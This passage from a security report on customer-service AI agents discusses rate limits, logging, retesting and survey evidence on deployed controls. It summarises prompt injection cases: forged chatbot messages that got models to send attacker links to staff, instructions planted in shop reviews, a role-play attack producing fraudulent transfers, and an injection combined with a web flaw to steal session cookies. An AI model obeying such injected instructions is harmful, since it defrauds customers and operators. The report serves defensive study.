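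### Limits on cost and concurrency

A single request caused the stall in Lakera's test, so a limit on the number of messages would not have prevented it. A useful limit applies to each customer's tool calls, processing time or spending. The server also has to handle requests separately so that a slow one does not hold up the rest.

A single spending cap for the whole service protects the operator's budget but can take the agent offline. Kaya and colleagues checked 200 websites and found 37 chatbots that were visible but did not work. Thirteen had run out of their OpenAI quota. The researchers attribute such failures to website owners' lack of expertise or resources, but an attacker could also use up a shared quota deliberately.

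Per-customer limits avoid this problem if the operator can tell customers apart, which is difficult when anonymous visitors can keep starting new sessions. They also slow attackers who try one wording after another. Palo Alto Networks' finance assistant had no rate limit, but the role-play attack needed only five attempts, and a limit strict enough to prevent that would frustrate many honest customers. A family planning a long trip can also generate many tool calls.

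### Logs

Logs help an operator discover an attack, find out which customers it affected and reverse the damage. They also show whether the agent did what it claimed, as they did for Palo Alto Networks' wallet transfers.

A log is much less useful if it leaves out what the model received. None of the eight plugins that accepted forged conversations showed the forgeries in the website owner's dashboard. The owner would have seen an ordinary opening message and a strange answer, and might have blamed the model. After Kaya and colleagues reported the problem, the developer of the most popular plugin fixed it. The second most popular plugin remained vulnerable but began logging a warning when it detected a forgery.

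Detailed logs contain customers' conversations and records, so they are worth stealing. The operator has to restrict who can read them and decide how long to keep them. Logging can help stop an attack in progress only if it triggers an alert to a person or program that can shut the agent down.

### Retesting after a change

Kaya and colleagues show that a change as reasonable as upgrading to a newer model can make an agent easier to attack. They built a simulated sales chatbot and tried to make it send a staff notification containing an attacker's link, using forged messages that appeared to come from the chatbot itself. With the least restrictive system prompt, the attack worked in two of ten runs on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and in all ten on the newer Claude Sonnet 4.

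Across 11 models, a stricter system prompt reduced the average success rate of forged messages that asked for unrelated programming work from 59% to 38%, but raised the average for the notification attack from 48% to 67%. These models are now old and ten runs is a small sample, so the exact rates matter less than the direction of the changes. A developer who tested only off-topic requests would have thought the new prompt was safer.

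A retest can find such reversals only if the developer has kept a set of attacks to repeat, and it will miss any method not in that set. Fifteen of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed had no fixed benchmark of any kind and relied instead on user feedback, monitoring and A/B tests. Retesting also delays upgrades. Some teams kept old models running beside new ones because switching could break workflows that depended on the old model's behaviour.

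### What testing a bare prototype can prove

Varda, Milliman's assistant and the two agents that Lakera tested all lacked controls that a careful company would add, so one could object that attacks on them prove little about real products. *eurostar chatbot analysis* makes a related criticism of Pen Test Partners' work on a live chatbot. It argues that the testers didn't demonstrate access to other users' data or any unauthorised action, and that the severity of a flaw depends on what the model is allowed to access or do. This is a fair judgement of the harm at the time. Donald himself said that the greater risk would come when the chatbot could handle personal data.

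A test without the usual controls shows which of them the design depends on. Amit's demonstration would show Varda's developers that the fares depend on the flights server checking the payment, and they could then test that check thoroughly. Lynch and Harang, like David C, want developers to plan for prompt injection to succeed, and testing an agent without its guardrail is a direct way to find out what would happen if it did.

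This reply gives a convincing reason to test prototypes, but it supports only some of the conclusions people draw from the tests. An attack on a bare prototype can show where damage could occur, but not how often the attack would succeed in a finished product, or which of two products would be safer if both had the same controls.

The choice of attacks also affects what the developer learns. Palo Alto Networks first tested its finance assistant with a general library of attacks and gave it a risk score of 11 out of 100. A second test identified the agent's tools and data and designed attacks around them, and the score rose to 71. The agent's content filters had worked well in the first test, which didn't take into account its ability to withdraw money. Palo Alto Networks sells the second kind of test. It also attributes part of the increase to more persistent attempts, so the two scores don't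 isolate the effect of knowing the agent's tools. Still, the second test produced fraudulent transfers that the first had missed.

Prototypes can also look safer than the finished product, because deployment connects the agent to other software with its own flaws. OECD's *Lenovo AI Chatbot Vulnerability Exposes Users to Cyberattacks* (2025) describes how researchers combined a prompt injection with a web flaw in Lenovo's customer-service chatbot, in an attack that could steal the session cookies that keep users logged in. A prototype without a website would not have had this weakness, which Lenovo has since fixed. Developers therefore also need to test the complete product, ideally switching off one control at a time, as OpenAI did for UK AISI.

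### Which controls deployed agents have

Kaya and colleagues provide the most direct evidence because they examined live websites. Besides the forged conversations, they found that chatbots on 13 of 100 online shops used customers' reviews or comments in their answers, so anyone who could post a review there might be able to plant instructions. The study focused on inexpensive plugins that small organisations use and excluded enterprise platforms, which the researchers expect to have fewer such problems.

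The companies that Pan and colleagues studied were more cautious. Besides the 20 interviews, the researchers surveyed people working on 86 deployed systems. Of these, 68% took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 52% mainly served the company's own employees. Some teams gave their agents read-only access, hid production systems behind restricted interfaces or matched the agent's permissions to the user's. Yet the teams said they put quality and correctness ahead of security, and relied on these restrictions to provide security indirectly. The study ran from April to November 2025. It drew on the researchers' professional networks, so it probably over-represents capable teams.

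These restrictions may be loosening. Help Net Security's *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (2026) describes a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers. Of these, 70% said their organisations let AI take actions that would have required human approval a year earlier. 84% said they could see how AI systems accessed their data, but only 49% could audit every action an agent took. Only a quarter chose explicit limits on what an agent may do as one of their two main controls.

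Other surveys found similar gaps. In one by the security company Salt, reported in ITPro's *AI agents have a mind of their own*, 12.5% of respondents could consistently trace an agent's work from instruction to outcome, and 17.5% could automatically stop an agent that misbehaved. Global Security Mag's *New Cequence & EMA Research* reports that 34% of organisations check an agent's authorisation when it attempts an action, and that 31% of agent pilots had stalled or ended, many of them leaving working credentials behind. Pogorelec's *AI agent API security hasn't caught up with agents already running* (2026) reports that four in ten companies had not yet worked out how their agents should log in to other software.

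Most of these figures cover agents of every kind, including internal ones, and respondents were describing their own organisations. Salt and Cequence also sell products for the problems they report. Organisations without dedicated controls for agents may still have some protection. Zeltser's *My Favorite Findings from the AI Security Decisions Report* found that agents' credentials, working data and orchestration software were the least likely to have dedicated controls, but that organisations most often relied on general security tools they already had. Such a tool might block a suspicious login, but it would not check whether a customer had paid for a flight.
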